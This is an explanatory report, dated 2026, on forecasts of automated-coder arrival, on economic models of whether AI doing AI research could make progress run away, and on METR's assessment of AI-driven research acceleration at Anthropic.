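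The requirement is hard to estimate. The first version of the model, from 2025, used METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose a horizon that an automated coder would need, then calculated how much effective compute would produce it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

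They therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume this quantity grows exponentially.

The simplest version of the calculation uses Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates: a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

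The final level matters much less here than it does with time horizons. Using the full model's uplift of 32 for an automated coder, instead of 20, would delay the date by less than four months. But the current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, the average answer was 4. With a doubling time of five months, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030 if the current uplift is 1.04, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

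The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, so the uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because the Mythos preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

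The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd notes that programmers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Lifland and colleagues argue that an overestimate doesn't affect the doubling time unless it is growing. It could well be growing, though, because people may exaggerate more when a new model impresses them.

The other new method uses AI companies' revenue. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because customers have to pay, which makes it hard to inflate. But total revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eight times a year in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI grew three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. Total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic's share of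 the revenue rose, and that effect can't continue once Anthropic earns most of it.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised to find that all three methods gave similar dates, which they call somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because one strong model such as Mythos raises time horizons, survey answers and revenue together.

Each forecaster then decided how much weight to give each method and adjusted the result for anything the model leaves out. Their August 2026 forecasts for the automated coder assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

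| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and definition, yet their median dates differ by up to 26 months and their 90% dates by up to 40 years. The model makes their assumptions explicit, but most of the uncertainty is in those assumptions. In another update in November 2026, the group moved its dates earlier.

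### Do the benchmarks match work inside AI companies?

Lifland and colleagues also compared recent progress with *AI 2027*, the fast scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, and concluded that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam was much harsher, arguing in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the scenario overestimates the length of tasks that AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Both assessments could be right, because Naam measured AI by what it does inside AI companies rather than by its benchmark scores.

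OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how often their AI agents succeed at tasks their staff assign. From these, Naam estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He then estimated that METR's tests would give the same models horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which would be nearly nine hours for OpenAI.

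Part of this gap arises because METR and the companies measure time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies' figures are for staff who already know the work. Naam acknowledges that an expert might be as much as ten times faster. If the difference were that large, it would explain most of the gap. At OpenAI, AI would then be about three times worse at real work than on the benchmark, and at Google about four times worse.

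Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates. METR had not measured these models on its old tasks, so he used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rules like this can give inaccurate predictions. In spring 2026, Todd used Anthropic's own capabilities index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for the Mythos preview, but METR then measured about half that.

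The company data also have problems. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both facts suggest that the charts overstate how well AI works alone. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same.

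If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay human-level AI by only about 20 months, because it amounts to five doublings at four months each. Naam accepts this and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because at OpenAI the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

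OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that allow a partial check. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

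The 80% estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those the curve is based on. If October's figure had been 44% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be nine minutes and would seem to have shrunk. The 50% estimate is less sensitive, since the same change would only lengthen its doubling time to about six months. Google's figures can't resolve this because they cover only one period.

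The date depends heavily on which success rate is required. At five months per doubling, OpenAI's 50% horizon would reach a working year in late 2030. Its 80% horizon would get there in early 2031 if it began to double every four months, but not until about 2047 if it continued at its March-to-October pace. Naam's comparison therefore shifts the date by a couple of years for work where 50% success is enough. For work that requires 80%, it may also change the slope of the trend, though the evidence for that is still thin.

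The 80% horizon may lag because some requests at work are impossible to complete. Benchmark tasks are all possible and clearly described, but some work requests are confused, and others depend on broken tools or on facts that nobody wrote down. If 20% of requests are impossible for such reasons, no AI can reach 80% success at any task length. Naam adjusted for this, but the result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment.

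Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had used METR's trend and similar ones to argue for early dates. Epoch AI had earlier pointed out that time horizons differ by many orders of magnitude between kinds of work, which is a reason to expect such gaps. On a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, the best AI systems then available succeeded little more than 40% of the time. OpenAI's agents are also uneven, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

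A job requires less reliability when the result is easier to check. If a test shows at once whether a program works, a company can run several agents on the same problem and keep the one that succeeds, so a 50% success rate may be enough. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers already run at least four agents at a time. Extra attempts help much less when judging the result takes as long as producing it. METR's November tests included such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful.

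## Would AI that does AI research make progress run away?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that progress could slow down even if machines took over all the research at an AI company, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

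### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI that can do all its researchers' work, and a fixed number of chips to run it on. The AI discovers an algorithm that halves the computation each copy needs. The company can now run twice as many copies on the same chips, or a more capable version, and use the added research capacity to look for the next improvement.

However, researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

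Economists combine these effects in a standard model of growth:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

Here A is the level of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software four times as good improves half as fast for the same effort. λ sets how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 52% faster.

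While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire and buy equipment. Once AI does it, better software means more research effort on the same chips, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and absorbing the proportion into the constant, gives:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

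Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for all doublings, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | No limit |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 15 times |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 71% | 3.4 times |

If the first doubling takes four months, an infinite number of doublings takes five years when r is 1.2 and less than 14 months when r is 3.

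Every task needs some computation, so software can get only a limited amount of work out of a fixed set of chips, and its efficiency cannot keep doubling forever. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, which can improve only twofold by using the chip better. Training a new model also takes time. In the r = 3 example, the tenth doubling would take about five days, less time than developers need for a large training run today.

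The size of the jump therefore depends on how far software can improve before it reaches such limits. If the limit is a thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings), software reaches it in about 30 months when r is 1.2 and 13 months when r is 3.

The jump could still be large if r were slightly below 1. Suppose automation suddenly gives a company 100 times the research effort, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. Progress at first becomes 6.3 times as fast, then loses about 7% of its speed each time software doubles. Software would have to double about 27 times, a hundred-millionfold improvement, before progress fell back to its old pace, and it would probably reach its limits long before that.

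### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If software efficiency has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year and research effort triples each year, r is 1.

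The best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on r in 2025. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated what would follow full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. They guessed a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

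Those percentages depend on how far software can improve, which nobody can measure yet. The Forethought researchers asked various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. In a later discussion, one of the researchers called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the simulation should have used a much wider range, which would give very large jumps a higher probability.

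The formula also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore splits r into separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a chip yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit how fast research can go, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress runs away only if both returns are above 1.

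Under Tadepalli's assumptions, a company that has automated half its research tasks can do at most about six times as much research as its people could alone, however many copies of the AI it runs. At 90%, the limit is about 370 times as much. Progress could therefore run away even while people still do some of the tasks, as long as their share keeps shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 from the growth of METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return, based on other researchers' estimates of algorithmic progress, is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress runs away in 49% of simulations that draw values from these ranges.

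That 49% mostly reflects poor data on efficiency. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The capability return has more room for error. Even if AI were improving at real research only half as fast as METR's tasks suggest, the central estimate of that return would still be about 1.7.

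### Whether experiments hold up the research

AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments, because testing a new training method usually means training a model with it. Better software can give a company more AI researchers without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Tadepalli leaves this limit on experiments out of the model, and it is the most serious objection to a fast explosion.

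How serious it is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, written σ, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry.

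The value of σ matters a lot once AI labour becomes abundant. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times the labour with the same chips. Its research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than double.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, runaway progress still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. They think this is implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have caused runaway progress without AI.

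When σ is exactly 1, λ has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. If that share is half, the r = 1.2 example falls to 0.6 and progress slows down. The r = 3 example falls to 1.5. Progress still runs away, but each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before instead of 71%, and all the doublings together take 12 times as long as the first instead of 3.4 times.

There are reasonable arguments for both high and low values of σ. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so better thinking can replace some computing power. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large tests.

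To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it.

When they measured computing power directly, they found a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive over time, because the largest models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more large experiments.

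The data are too weak to settle which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power at most of the companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, so the estimate of −0.10 provides little evidence about what happens when that number changes. The estimate of 2.58 is based on how companies responded to price changes when all their researchers were human, but automation could increase research labour far beyond anything in the data.

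Even if labour and computing power are complements, the limit on how far extra labour alone can raise research effort may be high. If σ is 0.8 and both inputs are equally important at the start, unlimited labour could raise research effort 16-fold. This limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a period of very fast progress.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done each time its models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and whether that is enough for progress to sustain itself. This approach avoids estimating σ.

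They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs also triple, which makes r equal to 1. Judging by past models, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Progress can continue without more people or chips only if those seven points make the company's research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

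The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. To meet the threshold, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold.

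Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and labour is only part of research. If labour accounts for half, a fourfold gain in it only doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs only tripled, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would mean a lower r and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

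Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very rough" and conclude that the loops are probably not yet strong enough to make progress run away, but are getting stronger. The gain per point is an average over more than a year, so it may well understate the gain from recent points.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that use the same amount of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Training then needs about half as much computing power as before, but that can't fall much further until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster. It may help much less with designing new kinds of model.

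Some algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing might discover better algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. But companies may have found so many of these algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips became the constraint, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need such large training runs.

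Money creates a slower feedback loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. This loop can sustain acceleration even if software improvements alone cannot, but companies have to build data centres and power supplies first.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) instead starts from the speed of progress and calculates how much AI must be helping. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra argues that for this to be true, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

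Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If each initially contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress, because their contribution has to rise from one half to one and a half. If algorithms initially contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She widens the range to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

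This step holds up well. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast as they have been to double the pace of overall progress. If it has grown tenfold a year, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Both figures are near or above the top of Cotra's range.

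Next, she allows for experiments, assuming that labour and experimental computing power matter equally and that σ is 1. Research effort then grows with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times the labour to improve algorithms two to three times as fast.

This is the least certain step, because it relies on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine. The company would need only about three to five times the labour if labour accounted for two-thirds of research effort instead of half, but eight to 27 times if labour accounted for one-third. If σ were 0.5, with both inputs equally important, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve three times as fast. So if METR is right about both the size of the speed-up and its cause, labour and experiments are probably not strong complements, at least over the range that Anthropic has covered so far.

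Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. A company has to keep increasing its research effort just to maintain the faster pace, but it can't hire people much faster than before, so AI's help has to keep growing. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

The growth model suggests that ten may be too low. Suppose r is 1, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and the faster pace has lasted six months. At twice the usual pace, algorithms are now about 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so each further improvement takes 1.7 times the research effort. Since effort grows with the square root of labour, that takes three times the labour, which raises the requirement from fourfold to 12-fold. At three times the usual pace, it rises from ninefold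 to 81-fold. A higher r would make the 12-fold and 81-fold figures smaller, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow more slowly.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, close to her estimate. In April they reported four times. That increase would have passed the threshold Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining progress if both figures were accurate and the company's models had gained fewer than about seven index points in between. If labour is only half of research effort, the limit falls to about four points. But both figures are self-reports and may not be comparable.

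Cotra uses an uplift of ten times to mean that each researcher works as though ten days passed for every day in the outside world. This is different from having ten times the staff, because ten people working at once duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

Anthropic's code output gives a lower estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and σ between coding and other work is 1, then their overall output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

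The same figure limits how severe the bottleneck from other work can be. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of thinking, planning and discussion to be useful, researchers who could code instantly and spent all their time on that other work would get twice as much of it done, so they could use only twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, either other work is not such a strict bottleneck or much of the code is of little use.

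Much of the new code could well be of little use. AI tends to write longer code than people do, and when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for tools and tests they would never have bothered to write themselves. If half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful code rose fourfold and researchers' overall output only doubled.

Even the higher estimate is far below Cotra's. By her method, an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of progress, overall progress would be only about a third faster, not twice as fast. For Anthropic's researchers to be ten times as fast overall while writing eight times as much code, they would also have to be about 12 times as productive at everything besides coding. AI may have improved greatly since the spring, and it may help researchers choose and interpret experiments as well as write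 code. Otherwise, something besides faster researchers must explain part of the speed-up METR measured.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Her assumption about experiments makes compounding harder. If research effort grows only with the square root of labour, software must improve enough to make up for the missing experiments, and with a fixed supply of chips r must be above 2 instead of 1. Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, though its range goes up to 3.6.

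## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR thinks most of the increase comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. The assessment covers no other company.

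### What METR was allowed to see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code its teams wrote and how much it spent on running AI agents. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information.

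The unreleased models were especially important. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. All three are better than any model the public has seen, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material.

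Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given that Anthropic itself says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

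Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. There are some reasons to trust it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic before, finding in May 2026 that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

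METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

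This record makes it unlikely that METR set out to please Anthropic, but METR could still be wrong. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed about it.

### How much faster is progress?

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In its report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR compares the past year's benchmark gain with the gain over the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

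The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic would need 11 months to make what used to be a year's progress if the figure were 1.1, and about four months if it were 2.9. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

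The estimate has risen as the data has expanded to include newer models. The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic's September document on Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

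Without the unreleased models, the scores could also be explained by a one-time jump in progress with the Mythos preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. A jump worth one year's progress, added to a year of normal progress, would also produce two years' progress in one. But the following year would then bring only one year's progress, whereas a steeper trend would bring two again.

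The three unreleased models support the steeper trend, because they kept improving quickly after the jump. However, Anthropic finished training all of them within about four months. Results from a few more models could greatly strengthen the evidence for the new trend or lower the estimate again.

The index also relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so the scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness in ordinary work. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. But it also says the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

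### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The published argument that AI caused the acceleration works mostly by elimination. METR had expected any large acceleration to be difficult, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. Some input would have to grow very fast to overcome both obstacles. METR is confident that this input wasn't training compute, which had not begun to grow faster. Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. The remaining candidate is AI, which Anthropic's researchers were using more and more.

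An argument like this is weak if it overlooks a possible explanation. METR may also have had direct evidence, but as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether METR measured AI's contribution or inferred it from the lack of another explanation.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom completes research by itself. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

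An earlier experiment shows that the public models could do little alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% gain in speed takes human contributors about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. People would have gained about 4% for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

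The test was hard because contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Anthropic's unreleased models are also stronger than the ones METR tested. Even so, the result fits the staff's description. An AI that can't run a good research project by itself may still save researchers a lot of time by writing their code, monitoring their experiments and finding their mistakes.

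### Are the researchers really 12 times as productive?

In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on the company's chat system that people put little effort into answering. An individual's gain is also different from the company's, since work can pile up waiting for a review, a decision or an available chip.

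Staff could also judge their speed correctly but overestimate how much value it adds. In a May 2026 survey of AI use (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One likely reason is that AI makes some low-value work so easy that people do much more of it. For example, a researcher might make ten charts in the time one used to take, when only one was needed.

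Anthropic's April figure of a fourfold productivity gain had already met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would do just as well without any AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post called this very unlikely and said that anyone who believed it should expect advanced AI much sooner.

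The amount of code staff write is easier to count but harder to interpret. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day to calculate that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

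The 12-fold figure roughly matches Cotra's estimate of the necessary speed-up, but this supports METR's conclusion only weakly at best, because her estimate is very uncertain and the polls could be wrong by a large factor. The test scores are much better evidence of acceleration than the staff's self-reports.

### Was Anthropic catching up, or spending more?

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. If a company starts the year six index points behind the best model and finishes level with it, and the best score rises by 15 points that year, the company's own score rises by 21. That is 40% faster than the frontier, even if the frontier itself is moving no faster than before. Catching up can also be easier than leading, because other companies have already shown what works.

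The figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which fits this explanation. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

But a company can't keep catching up once it is level with its rivals, and Anthropic's newest internal models are ahead of everything on the market. The estimate of 1.4 may also be too low. METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably only the released models of other companies, so the comparison would miss any recent acceleration inside those companies.

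According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

This can be true even if METR is right that training compute did not grow faster. A company can spend more on experiments, data, staff and training tasks, none of which counts as training compute. Some of the disagreement may also be about labels. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of coding agents, an economist could count the cost as higher spending, while METR would count the agents' work as a contribution from AI.

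If higher spending caused the acceleration, progress will slow when spending stops growing so fast. If better AI caused it, the next model should help AI development more than the last one did, even on the same budget.

Progress has also sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Performance jumped once with these models, then grew two to three times as fast as that of other models. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes much of that change. The arrival of reasoning models therefore can't easily explain a second acceleration in October 2025, but another new training method could have had a similar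 effect.

These alternatives could explain much of the 1.9, but they are less likely to explain all of it, especially in the most recent months, when Anthropic was no longer behind. The safest reading is that AI has noticeably sped up progress at Anthropic, perhaps by as little as 20% or as much as 100%.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published figures on how much of their research AI can do. People often quote these figures side by side, but the figures measure different things.

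In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to classify the tasks, so classification errors could affect the trend.

OpenAI reports how often its agents complete the tasks that staff give them, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. These figures don't cover the work that staff keep for themselves. An agent could complete nearly everything it is given because researchers give it only easy tasks.

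| Company | What it reports | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Its own models rated the work |
| OpenAI | Success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Staff may have changed what they delegate |
| Google | Success rate on delegated tasks of different lengths | 80% at about nine minutes, by Naam's estimate | One period, so no trend |

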